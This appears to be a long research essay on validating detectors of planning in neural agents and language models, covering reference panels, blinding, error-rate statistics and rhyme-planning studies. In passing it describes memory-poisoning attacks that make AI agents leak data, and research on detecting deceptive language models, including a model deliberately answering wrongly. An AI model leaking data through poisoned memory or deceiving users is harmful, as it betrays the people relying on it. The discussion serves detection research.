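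Computer security offers an example of this mistake. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) evaluates a detector for attacks that plant false entries in an AI agent's memory to make it leak data. The first estimate of its false-positive rate came from sessions in which an attack had occurred but the defences had prevented a leak. A follow-up study covered 4,160 ordinary sessions with 13 models, in which the agent was asked to look up relevant facts and email its team. The detector raised a false alarm every time an agent consulted its memory, whether for one fact or five, before sending an email, a sequence that occurs in both attacks and ordinary work.

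Skill is harder to match across agents than memory. Chung and colleagues trained all their agents for the same number of steps, and Thinker still solved the most levels. A skilled agent wastes fewer moves, which probably makes its route easier to predict whether or not it plans. If the planners on a panel are also the best players, a probe that benefits from predictable routes will appear to detect planning.

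MuZero allows two comparisons that separate search from skill. In Hamrick and colleagues' experiments, the finished Sokoban agent solved 97 per cent of levels with search and 85 per cent without it. An evaluator could compare the finished agent with and without search, which keeps the weights the same but changes the skill. The evaluator could also compare the finished agent without search to an earlier saved version that solves 85 per cent of levels with search, so that the two have equal skill but different amounts of training.

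| What the detector responds to | Same weights, search on or off | Equal skill, search on or off |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Scores differ | Scores equal |
| Amount of training | Scores equal | Scores differ |
| Search | Scores differ | Scores differ |

A detector that responds to both skill and training could still pass, so the evaluator should also compare the agents on positions where they choose the same move.

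Mazes allow an exact match, because an engineer could train the two networks proposed earlier, one that searches and one that follows a table, on several hundred of them. It seems best to run two panels, a maze panel with reliable labels and perfect matching, and a Sokoban panel with more realistic networks but less certain labels. The evaluator should report error rates separately for each panel, because a low rate on mazes may not carry over to Sokoban.

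The detector's input also needs to be matched across agents. Chung and colleagues gave the predictor a sequence of five items for the DRC (the current board and four sets of hidden states) and only two for the IMPALA agent. This did no harm because they trained a separate predictor for each agent, but a detector trained on all the agents together could identify the DRC from the number of items alone.

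### Testing on unfamiliar agents

Evaluators should divide the panel by agent, never by decision. A detector trained on half of an agent's decisions and tested on the other half can succeed by recognising the agent instead of detecting planning. Agents with the same architecture but different training seeds can also resemble each other, so the hardest and most useful test is on an architecture that played no part in building the detector. With five architectures, the evaluator can build the detector on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each architecture has been tested once.

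A detector can rank the agents in a new architecture correctly and still misclassify some of them. Suppose that in the first four architectures, reactive agents score about 0.2 and planners about 0.6, so the evaluator sets the threshold at 0.4. In the fifth, reactive agents score 0.5 and planners 0.9. The two groups are as far apart as before, but every reactive agent is now above the threshold and is classified as a planner. The evaluator should report the errors at the frozen threshold rather than choose a new one after seeing the labels.

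The way an agent is built for a panel may affect how well a detector works on it. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their InterpBench networks, possibly because they trained the networks until the replacement tests gave perfect results. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. Some of the methods they compared depend on gradients, and may have done badly because of how the networks were trained. A planning detector that uses gradients could have the same problem, which is another reason to include agents from several sources.

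Adding randomised networks to the panel takes little extra work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing a result on a trained network with results on altered versions of it, such as one with random weights, one with a single block reset, or one from earlier in training. If the trained network scores higher than all of B randomised copies, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies are enough for p < 0.05.

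Comparing agents with their randomised copies can't replace testing the detector on trained reactive agents, because training changes reactive agents too. If a detector flags 15 of 20 well-trained reactive agents but none of their randomised copies, its false-positive rate is 75 per cent on the trained agents, which are the ones that matter.

### Blinding the analyst

An analyst who knows an agent's name knows what verdict to expect, so the analyst should receive only activations in a standard format, without search code, agent names or descriptive layer names. To test interventions, the analyst can send the desired change to a colleague who runs the agent and returns its moves. Under these rules the analyst can't read MuZero's search tree directly, but a detector is only needed for agents whose search code can't be read.

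The recordings can still reveal the agent's identity, because MuZero calls its network dozens of times per move during a search, while a reactive policy calls its network once. The evaluator could add decoys, such as reactive agents that also run their networks on 50 random positions before each move and discard the results. An analyst who flags these decoys as planners is detecting extra computation rather than planning. The evaluator can also test the blinding by asking the analyst to guess each agent's architecture, and the blinding has failed if the guesses are much better than chance.

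Blinding is harder when the analyst is an AI system whose training data may include descriptions of the agent. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*) built an automated analyst from the language model Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the components of six circuits that human researchers had already explained, and it ran its own experiments to work out what each component does. Its explanations agreed fairly well with the published ones.

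When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about one of these circuits without giving it any experimental results, it listed the exact components and their functions. During the analysis, Claude had not mentioned that it recognised the task, most of its explanations had avoided the original paper's terms, and it had made mistakes. Different wording and mistakes are therefore not good evidence that an analyst worked something out for itself. For another circuit, Claude showed no sign of having memorised the paper but could guess a similar algorithm from the task alone.

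To find out how much the analyst depended on the evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the real experimental results with shuffled ones:

mixed result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The analyst's accuracy fell sharply only when α was above 0.7, so memory alone can't explain its performance. It is unclear why accuracy was stable at lower values, since Claude may have relied on memory or recovered the pattern despite the noise.

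A panel of reference agents allows a clearer test of whether an analyst is relying on memory. The literature describes the DRC as a Sokoban agent that plans, so such an analyst should report planning for anything that looks like a DRC. To check for this, the evaluator can train a network with the DRC's architecture to follow a fixed table and submit it in the same format. The evaluator should also keep the test agents and their labels unpublished, or later AI systems may learn them in training.

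Published answers can be wrong too. Researchers had described one component in a small language model as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. Scoring against the published description would have penalised an automated analyst for a reasonable answer that disagreed with it.

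### AI agents rediscover planning in the DRC

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, published in October 2026, comes close to using an automated analyst as a planning detector. It evaluates Station, an environment in which six AI agents choose research questions, run experiments and share their findings. The six agents received a trained model-free Sokoban agent and had to find out whether agents of this kind form internal plans and how any such plans guide their behaviour. The six worked without internet access or human help.

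The evaluation divided Bush and colleagues' results into 11 findings. Across three runs, Station recovered an average of 8.33 of these, or 75.8 per cent. Other AI research systems recovered 6 to 19 per cent, partly because they chose early on unsuitable properties for their probes to predict.

| Type of finding | Number of findings | Recovered by Station |
|---|---|---|
| Probes can read future behaviour | 4 | 99.1% |
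| How plans form and change | 4 | 63.9% |
| Interventions change the plan | 3 | 60.5% |

Station's agents seem better at finding information in a network than at showing how the network uses it. However, the score for interventions depends on only three items. One requires steering with a vector learned by the probe, and another requires levels with a short and a long route. Both are based on how Bush and colleagues ran their experiments, so the agents could have lost points for running a sound experiment with a different design.

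The grading was partly blind. One of the original researchers graded six reports without knowing which system had written them or how the automated grader had scored them. The researcher and the automated grader agreed on 64 of 66 judgements. Four of the six reports came from systems that recovered few findings, which probably made agreement easier.

Some of the AI models may have seen Bush and colleagues' paper in training, since it appeared in April 2025 and the models' knowledge cutoffs range from January 2025 to January 2026. The Station study acknowledges this but reports that the models did not recall most of the findings when asked directly. This is somewhat reassuring, because Haklay and colleagues used direct questioning to reveal what Claude remembered.

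The study does not measure Station's false-positive rate, because it gave Station only one agent, a presumed planner. A system that found planning in every network could have scored just as well. The research question also refers to "these plans" as if they exist, and the instructions for the final report permit leaving out negative results that aren't important to the main story. To use Station as a detector, an evaluator would have to give it a mix of planners and reactive agents, ask a neutral question, and require a verdict on each agent.

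### How many agents a panel needs

Suppose a frozen detector raises no false alarms on 20 independent reactive agents. Its true false-positive rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of no false alarms among n agents is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 agents, the bound is 13.9 per cent. To show that the rate is below 5 per cent, the evaluator must test 59 reactive agents with no false alarms. One false alarm raises the required number to 93.

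| Reactive agents tested | Upper bound with no false alarms | Upper bound with one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 7.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 299 | just under 1% | 1.6% |

The same calculation applies to misses, so showing that both rates are below 5 per cent also requires at least 59 planners. Training over a hundred agents to play Sokoban well would take a lot of compute. Training as many small maze agents should take much less, which is another advantage of a separate maze panel.

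When a detector makes several errors, the evaluator can use the Clopper-Pearson method, which computes a range of plausible error rates from the number of errors and the number of trials. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) used this method to check an explanation of a small network that solves logic problems. They counted the test inputs on which the explanation and the network disagreed, and calculated a confidence interval for the rate of disagreement.

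In the first example of error rates, the detector missed two of 20 planners and falsely flagged five of 20 reactive agents. The 95 per cent intervals are 1.2 to 31.7 per cent for misses and 8.7 to 49.1 per cent for false alarms. They overlap too much for the panel to show which kind of error is more common.

### A thousand decisions from one agent

If a detector misreads some feature of an agent's network, it will probably make the same mistake on many of that agent's decisions. It is therefore better to count agents than decisions, even though one agent can supply thousands of decisions in minutes.

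Let ρ be the correlation between the detector's errors on two decisions by the same agent. If ρ is 0, the decisions are independent. If ρ is 1, the detector is either right or wrong on all of an agent's decisions. With k agents and m decisions from each, the number of independent decisions that would carry the same information is approximately

effective number = k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For ten agents, 1,000 decisions each and ρ = 0.5, the effective number of decisions is 10,000 / 500.5, or about 20. Recording a million decisions from each agent would not help, because the effective number can't exceed k/ρ for k agents, which is also 20 here. If the evaluator instead took 100 decisions from each of 100 agents, the total would still be 10,000, but the effective number would rise to 198.

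A detector that performs badly on only a few agents can produce a correlation near 0.5. Suppose it raises no false alarms on eight reactive agents and flags half the decisions of the other two. The overall false-positive rate is 10 per cent. The variance between agents is 0.04 and the total variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the correlation ρ is 0.04/0.09, or 0.44. Treating the 10,000 decisions as independent gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Accounting for the correlation raises it to about 6 points.

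Whole agents can be correlated too. If 20 reactive agents come from four architectures with five seeds each, and ρ within an architecture is 0.5, they provide about as much information as 6.7 independent agents. If the detector makes no errors on them, the upper bound on its error rate is then roughly 36 per cent instead of 13.9. The sample size for estimating performance on new architectures is the number of architectures tested. A detector that works on all five architectures in a panel could still fail on up to 45 per cent of new ones, even if those five were a random sample.

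Chung and colleagues' error bars have a similar problem. They trained three copies of each agent and three predictors for each copy, then calculated standard errors over the nine runs. If runs on the same copy have a correlation of 0.5, the nine runs provide only as much information as 4.5 independent runs. The gap between 40 and 87 per cent for MuZero is probably still large enough to be reliable after correcting for this, but small differences between agents may not be.

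A simple way to handle correlated decisions is to calculate one error rate per agent and analyse those rates. Another is to resample whole agents by repeatedly drawing a panel of the same size from the original agents, with repeats allowed, and recording how much the result varies. Neither method can make a panel of ten agents representative of agents in general.

### Choosing a threshold

Most planning detectors produce a score, such as a probe's gain over a baseline or the success rate of an intervention. The evaluator turns the score into a verdict by setting a threshold. A lower threshold catches more planners but also flags more reactive agents as planners, so a single pair of error rates describes only one threshold.

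Suppose five planners score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and five reactive agents score 0.65, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Threshold | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 60% |

Plotting the share of planners caught against the false-positive rate for every threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen planner scores higher than a randomly chosen non-planner. It is 0.5 for a detector that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. In the example, the planner scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so the area is 0.84.

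Gupta and colleagues used this area to compare methods for locating circuits. The method with the best overall results still did worse than almost all the others on one of the 16 tasks. A planning detector could likewise do well on average but fail on one kind of agent, so the evaluator should publish the curve for each architecture as well as for the whole panel.

The area under the ROC curve isn't enough for someone who has to act on a detector's result, because two detectors can have the same area even though one catches far more planners at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. The evaluator should choose the threshold on the second set of agents, according to which errors matter most in the intended use, and report the false-positive and false-negative rates on the third set.

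### Scoring hybrids

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't suit agents that plan only some of the time, because it hides the variation in their behavior. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* found that Gemma-2-2B solves some programming tasks by planning and others by improvising, with no clear pattern to when it does each.

Agent C plans at six junctions and looks up its moves on the other 34 squares, so the correct share of planned decisions is 15 per cent. The table compares three detectors that estimate, for each square, the probability that Agent C plans there. The last column is the average squared difference between this probability and the correct answer, which is 1 at a junction and 0 elsewhere.

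| Detector's output | Estimated share of planned decisions | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 on every square | 100% | 0.85 |
| 0.15 on every square | 15% | 0.13 |
| 0.8 at junctions, 0.1 elsewhere | 20.5% | 0.015 |

The second detector estimates the share exactly but can't distinguish junctions from other squares. The third overestimates the share but clearly identifies the planned decisions. Evaluators should therefore report both numbers.

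The MuZero hybrid that tosses a coin before each move can test whether a detector's estimates rise with the true amount of planning. Let q be the share of moves with search, h the share of searched moves that the detector flags, and f the share of unsearched moves that it flags. It should flag

q × h + (1 − q) × f

of all moves. With h = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a hybrid that searches on 25 per cent of its moves would have 30 per cent flagged. The evaluator can recover the true share by subtracting f and dividing by h − f, which gives 0.2/0.8, or 25 per cent. This correction assumes that h and f are the same at every value of q. The evaluator can check this by changing the odds of the coin.

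### Requiring two signatures

Combining two tests seems an easy way to reduce false alarms. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* requires that the model encodes a future word or symbol before producing it, and that this encoding influences the output leading up to it. *What's the plan?* similarly requires evidence that a model has chosen a goal and that the goal shapes the words before it.

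If each of two signatures falsely appears in 10 per cent of reactive agents and their errors are independent, both will appear in 1 per cent. But if the same agents fool both tests, the combined rate is still 10 per cent. For two tests with the same error rate p and a correlation r between their errors, the probability that both err is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Requiring both signatures also misses more planners, because a planner that fails either test goes undetected. The table assumes that each test alone misses 10 per cent of planners, and that the tests' misses are as strongly correlated as their false alarms.

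| Correlation between errors | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Tests that share a component are likely to have correlated errors. A probe for the agent's route and an intervention that uses that probe's vector could both respond to a reflex stored as a direction. A probe and a thinking-time test have less in common, but a recurrent reflex agent whose memory takes time to settle might pass both.

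The evaluator can measure how much the two tests' errors overlap by running both tests on every agent in the panel. If each test flags ten of 100 reactive agents and their errors are independent, both tests would flag about one of the same agents. If they instead share eight, the second test removes only two of the first test's ten false alarms. To claim a combined false-positive rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the evaluator would need at least 299 independent reactive agents, none of them flagged by both tests.

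## What a calibrated detector can say about an opaque agent

Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of the planners and 10 per cent of the non-planners in a validation panel, and then flags an opaque agent. To judge whether that agent plans, an evaluator needs to know what share of flagged agents are planners. The 90 per cent figure is the share of planners that get flagged, so it does not by itself give the probability that this agent plans.

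### How often a positive verdict is right

The reliability of a detector's verdict on an opaque agent depends on the base rate, which is the share of planners among similar agents. If one agent in ten plans, a group of 100 contains ten planners and 90 non-planners. The detector flags nine of the planners and nine of the non-planners, so a positive verdict is right only half the time. A negative verdict is much more reliable, because only one of the 82 agents it clears is a planner.

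| Share of planners | Positive verdicts that are right | Negative verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.3% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 98.8% |
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 9 in 10 | 98.8% | 50% |

If π is the share of planners, s the share of planners that the detector flags (its sensitivity) and f its false-positive rate, the share of positive verdicts that are right is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

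Equivalently, a positive verdict multiplies the odds that an agent is planning by s/f. That factor is 9 here, so odds of 1 to 9 become even. An evaluator who doesn't know the base rate can report the factor and let readers apply it to their own prior odds.

The evaluator cannot estimate the base rate of planners from the panel, because they decided how many planners to put in it. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* makes the same point about medical studies that recruit people with and without a disease separately.

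A small panel also limits how reliable a positive verdict can be. If the detector raises no false alarms on 59 reactive agents, its true false-positive rate could still be almost 5 per cent. If the detector's sensitivity is 90 per cent and one agent in ten is a planner, a positive verdict might then be right only 67 per cent of the time. Raising that figure to 95 per cent would require a false-positive rate of about 0.5 per cent, and therefore a panel of nearly 570 reactive agents with no false alarms.

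### Estimating the share of planners

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. It is the correction used earlier to recover how often a MuZero hybrid searched, applied to agents instead of moves. If the detector flags a share q of the agents, the estimated share of planners is

π = (q − f) / (s − f)

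Suppose the detector flags 90 per cent of planners and 10 per cent of non-planners, and it flags 36 of 200 opaque agents, or 18 per cent. The estimated share of planners is (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 10 per cent. About 18 of the 36 flagged agents should then be planners, but the calculation can't show which ones.

Even if s and f are exactly right, sampling error alone gives the estimated share of planners a 95 per cent range of roughly 3 to 17 per cent. Uncertainty about f matters more. If the figure of 10 per cent came from two false alarms on 20 reactive agents, the true rate could be anywhere from 1.2 to 31.7 per cent. If f is 1.2 per cent, the estimated share of planners rises to 19 per cent. If f is 18 per cent or more, false alarms could account for every flag.

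The formula can also give a negative estimate. If the detector flags only 12 of the 200 agents, the estimate is −5 per cent, because false alarms alone should have produced about 20 flags. The low count may be due to chance, or the panel's false-positive rate may not apply to these agents.

### When error rates carry over

A false-positive rate is an average over different kinds of non-planners. If kind k makes up a share wₖ of them and the detector flags a share fₖ of that kind, then

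f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

The average can change for two reasons. The opaque agents may be of the same kinds as the panel's but in different proportions, in which case the evaluator can recalculate f if the new proportions are known. They may also include a kind that the panel lacked, in which case the evaluator cannot calculate the missing rate. The same applies to sensitivity.

Several differences could create a new kind of agent:

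- **Plan format.** A probe built for timed lists of actions would miss the DRC's map of arrows.
- **Architecture.** An intervention strong enough to steer the DRC may be too weak for a ResNet.
- **Task.** A test that looks for gains from search would find them when MuZero plays Go but not when it plays Hero.
- **Scale.** A larger network may use different layers for the same job, or have room for reflexes that a small one could not hold.

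Planners may also have no common mechanism to detect. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program that often makes a certain type of attack. Its opponents can learn to expect the attack, but the program may have no component that represents it, because each instance comes from a separate search. Planners might likewise behave alike without sharing any internal property that a probe could learn from one planner and find in another.

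### Reference cases that are too clear

Medical researchers have studied what happens when the people in a trial are easier to diagnose than the patients a doctor will see. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a test can appear better than it is unless the study includes a broad enough range of sick and healthy people. Their two examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen test for cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection, which had both raised high hopes and then disappointed doctors.

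Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain the cause. Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale such as blood sugar. A measurement error is most likely to change the diagnosis of someone close to the cut-off, so a test makes more mistakes in a group with many borderline cases. A pregnancy test, for example, would be more accurate among visitors to an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are in the earliest stages of pregnancy.

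They also give a hypothetical example of a doctor considering a test for a bacterial infection that affects 10 per cent of his patients with coughs and colds. One study compared infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with people attending its orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity of 97 per cent and a false-positive rate of 3 per cent. At those rates, 78 per cent of the doctor's positive results would be correct. Another study, in the general population, found a sensitivity of 72 per cent and a false-positive rate of 8 per cent, at which only 50 per cent would be correct. The accuracy of real tests also varies between groups of patients. In one study, a positive exercise test multiplied the odds of coronary artery disease by 3.8 in people with high blood pressure and by 17.0 in people with lower blood pressure. At a base rate of 10 per cent, a positive result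 would mean a 30 per cent chance of disease in the first group and a 65 per cent chance in the second.

Planning is also a matter of degree. MuZero with 800 simulations in Go is an easy positive case, and a lookup table is an easy negative one. Opaque agents may be more like a network that looks a move or two ahead on a few decisions, or a reactive network whose features happen to predict its later moves. The table shows how a hypothetical detector would perform if the opaque agents were mostly borderline cases. Each share is a proportion of all planners or of all non-planners.

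| Agents | Flagged | Share in panel | Share among opaque agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners with deep search | 95% | 90% | 20% |
| Planners whose search rarely changes a move | 60% | 10% | 80% |
| Non-planners with a lookup table | 2% | 90% | 20% |
| Non-planners with a deep network | 30% | 10% | 80% |

The detector has a sensitivity of 91.5 per cent and a false-positive rate of 4.8 per cent on the panel, compared with 67 and 24.4 per cent among the opaque agents. If one agent in ten plans in each group, the share of positive verdicts that are right drops from 68 per cent on the panel to 23 per cent among the opaque agents, although the detector performs the same on each kind of agent in both groups.

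One error rate may improve even as the other worsens. In one of Usher-Smith and colleagues' simulations, a test moved from a high-risk group to a healthier population missed more disease but raised fewer false alarms, because most healthy people there were far from the cut-off. A planning detector could likewise miss more planners but raise fewer false alarms if most opaque agents are far from planning.

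Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend evaluating a test on the population where doctors will use it. That requires establishing those patients' true status, often with a slower, more certain examination. The nearest equivalent for a neural network is working out its algorithm from its weights, which researchers have only partly done even for the small DRC.

### Estimating errors without known labels

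Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed in 1980 that one can sometimes estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests without any known diagnoses. Their method is a latent-class model, which treats each person's true status as a hidden variable. It requires giving both tests to everyone in two groups with different rates of disease.

Suppose an evaluator runs a probe and a thinking-time test on 100 opaque agents trained on hard levels and 100 trained on easy ones (the counts are invented).

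| Result | Hard levels | Easy levels |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 51 | 16 |
| Only the probe positive | 15 | 10 |
| Only the thinking-time test positive | 11 | 16 |
| Both tests negative | 23 | 58 |

If the two tests err independently, the share of agents in a group for which both are positive is

πs₁s₂ + (1 − π)f₁f₂

The other results have similar formulas. Each group provides three independent numbers, since the fourth follows from the total. The two groups therefore provide six numbers for six unknowns: the sensitivity and false-positive rate of each test, and the share of planners in each group. Here, the probe has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, the thinking-time test has rates of 80 and 20 per cent, and planners make up 70 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other. Swapping planners and non-planners gives a second solution that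 fits equally well, so the evaluator also has to assume that the tests do better than chance.

The method relies on two further assumptions that planning detectors could easily violate. One is that the tests' errors are independent among planners and among non-planners. Suppose both tests flag every planner but also wrongly flag the same 20 per cent of reactive agents. If one group of 100 agents contains 50 planners and another contains ten, both tests flag the same 60 agents in the first group and the same 28 in the second. Because the tests always agree, the method would estimate that both are perfect and that the groups contain 60 and 28 planners. Those figures are correct counts of the agents with the property that both tests detect, which in this case isn't planning.

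The other assumption is that each test has the same error rates in both groups. Planners trained on easy levels may look fewer moves ahead and be harder to detect, which is the spectrum effect again. Two groups provide six numbers for six unknowns, so no data are left to check this assumption. A third group would add three numbers and only one unknown, leaving two numbers for a check.

### Planning in language models

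Researchers have looked for planning in language models without using reference agents. These models produce text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The model normally ended that line with "starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote "powerful habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it.

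*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) turns this pattern into two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word ("forward planning"), and the representation must also shape the text before the word so that it fits ("backward planning"). Neither condition requires the model to predict and compare the consequences of different options. A model could therefore meet both without meeting the definition of planning used for MuZero and the DRC, so a detector's error rates under one definition would not apply to the other.

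Four studies of openly available models reach different conclusions about couplets.

| Study | Models | Evidence sought | Result on couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | Gemma-2-2B | Features that encode a later word and influence the words before it | Improvisation |
| *What's the plan?* | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Effects of steering at the end of the first line | Planning in every model |
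| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion | Effects of changing rhyme features | Forward planning in larger models, little backward planning |
| *Where's the Plan?* | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion | Probes and patching, mainly at the line break | Causal effect at the line break in one model |

#### Gemma-2-2B

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* gave Gemma-2-2B the same first line that Claude had completed, and Gemma ended its line with "a crunchy habit". To count as planning, a feature had to point to a later word. Suppressing the feature also had to change the next token, change at least one token on the way to the later word, and remove that word from the output. No feature met all these criteria, and the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so the study concluded that Gemma had improvised.

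The procedure could have missed a plan. It examined only as many features as it needed to recover at least 60 per cent of the model's support for its next token, and it took them from only one type of layer, so it would not have detected a plan stored elsewhere.

The researchers also applied the procedure to 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. In one, the model had to sort a list by the second item of each entry, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for this "1" was active several tokens before the model wrote it. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket early and the program failed its test. The procedure labelled 13 tasks as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave neither label to the other 36. If it wrongly labelled 22 per cent of improvised tasks as planning, it would label about 13 of the 60 tasks that way even if the model never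 planned.

One result suggests that the labels reflect a real difference. The base version of Gemma-2-2B, which lacks the training to follow instructions, solved all 11 tasks labeled improvised but only seven of the 13 labeled planned. A split this uneven would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.016 by Fisher's exact test), but the planned tasks may be harder. To state an error rate, researchers would need networks known to plan or to improvise on the same tasks, and would have to count the unclear cases.

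#### Twenty-three models that seem to plan

*What's the plan?* steers models from one rhyme to another. For each of ten groups of rhyming words, the researchers averaged the activations at the end of 85 first lines. They took the difference between two groups' averages, multiplied it by 1.5 and added it to the activations at the end of new first lines. The models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced a correct one, except for the models that were worst at rhyming.

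An improviser could pass that test even if it chose the rhyme only at the end of the second line, because its choice would still depend on the activations at the word it has to rhyme with. The study therefore also tests whether the second line prepares for its ending, by removing the first line and the final word and having the model fill in the final word again. All 23 models chose a word from the intended rhyme group more often than chance.

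This result could still come from the topic of the poem. A first line that ends in "night" makes a second line about darkness more likely, and such a line may well end in "light" even if the model never planned a rhyme. The study's chance level is the average frequency of the other rhyme groups, which does not correct for this effect. A better control would repeat the test after asking the model for a second line that need not rhyme. The researchers also chose the layer and position where steering worked best for each model and pair of rhymes. Estimating an error rate would require running the whole procedure, including that choice, on models known to improvise.

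#### Planning and scale in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen first tested planning over a single word. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" if its next word will be "accountant". Of their 458 examples, 353 required "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77 per cent of the time. They therefore scored the two articles separately. The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model was also right on more than 80 per cent of the examples that required "an".

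They then looked for features that represented the coming noun. Switching these off made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had been wrong. Multiplying random features did not help. But the interventions hardly affected the examples that required "a". The model may have chosen "therapist" just as early as "accountant" but not needed the plan to pick "a", the more common article. A detector based on this intervention would miss such cases.

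The 14-billion-parameter model normally rhymed its couplets about 60 per cent of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced its rhyme features with those for another sound, it produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the altered and original lines, then had the model complete each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the remaining words of the altered line suited that rhyme no better than those of the original.

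*What's the plan?* reports the opposite for models of the same family, and the tests may explain why. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place, so the model could find a rhyme at the last moment whatever words came before. By their own account, their rule for identifying rhyme features finds only some of them, so it could miss a plan. Estimating the rule's false-negative rate would require networks with planted rhyme plans, where someone could count the features it misses.

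Hanna and Ameisen also give a reason for caution about probes. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a sentence introducing an animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the animal with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7. They then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested this way, the new animal appeared less than 10 per cent of the time. By their conditions, the probe's result was a false positive. But the intervention covered only the last position, and the model could still have read relevant information from earlier ones.

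#### Where the rhyme is stored

Gemma-3-12B also shows a gap between what a probe can read at the line break and what the model uses. *Where's the Plan?* found that probes predicted the coming rhyme better from the line break than from the first token of the second line. But patching in activations from a line with another rhyme, at every layer of the line break, changed none of 100 completions to that rhyme. The same patch changed 67 per cent of completions in Gemma-3-27B and at most 7 per cent in any of the other 12 models.

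Patching the word at the end of the first line changed the rhyme in most models, so the negative results apply to only one location. They don't show that these models improvise, since a model could read the rhyme word directly and still plan its line. The 100 completions come from only five pairs of first lines. Estimating an error rate would require many more pairs, as well as networks in which an engineer had chosen where to store the rhyme.

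Detectors are also hard to transfer because the location of the effect varies between models. Patching the rhyme word works in every layer of Qwen3-32B, but in Gemma-3-27B it stops working around layer 30, where the effect moves to the line break. A detector that patches the rhyme word in a late layer would therefore work on Qwen3-32B and fail on Gemma-3-27B. Model size doesn't predict the difference, because the line break has almost no effect in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while *What's the plan?* found a pronounced effect there in the much smaller Gemma2 9B.

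#### A language model known to improvise

If two detectors have the same target and disagree on a share d of models, their overall error rates must add up to at least d, because one of them is wrong about each of those models. Even this bound doesn't apply to these four studies, because they define planning differently.

Researchers could learn more from reference models built to plan or to improvise. To build a known improviser, they could train a small language model on couplets whose second line always has eight words, and block its access to the end of the first line until it writes the eighth word. The model could not prepare for a rhyme sound it had no information about. Nobody seems to have tried this. To build a known planner, they could have a separate program choose the final word first and insert it into the model's activations, and reward the model during training for leading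 up to that word. They would still have to check that the model uses this information before it reaches the end of the line.

### The same problem in deception research

Smith and colleagues examine several ways to cope with the shortage of labelled examples of deception, and some of their objections apply to planning. One method labels a model deceptive if its written reasoning states an intention to deceive. All the positive cases then contain written evidence, so the evaluation cannot show whether a detector would also catch deception that the model does not write down. A panel whose only planners are MuZero and its relatives has a similar weakness, because they all store their plans in an explicit search.

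Labels may not carry over between models either. One set of tests counted a wrong answer to a harmful question as deception if the model could otherwise have answered correctly. When Smith and colleagues ran an early version of the tests on Gemma 3 27B, the model often gave a wrong answer and then told the user it had done so on purpose, which doesn't look like an attempt to deceive.

They also considered training a known belief into a model, so that researchers could tell when it was lying. They concluded that someone would still have to check whether the training had worked, using much the same methods as for any other model. They accepted that a detector trained on simple cases might work on strategic deception, but nobody could show that it does without confirmed examples of such deception.

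### Checks that could narrow the gap

Engineers can build many of the missing cases for planning. The checks below are proposals, because nobody appears to have tried any of them on a planning detector.

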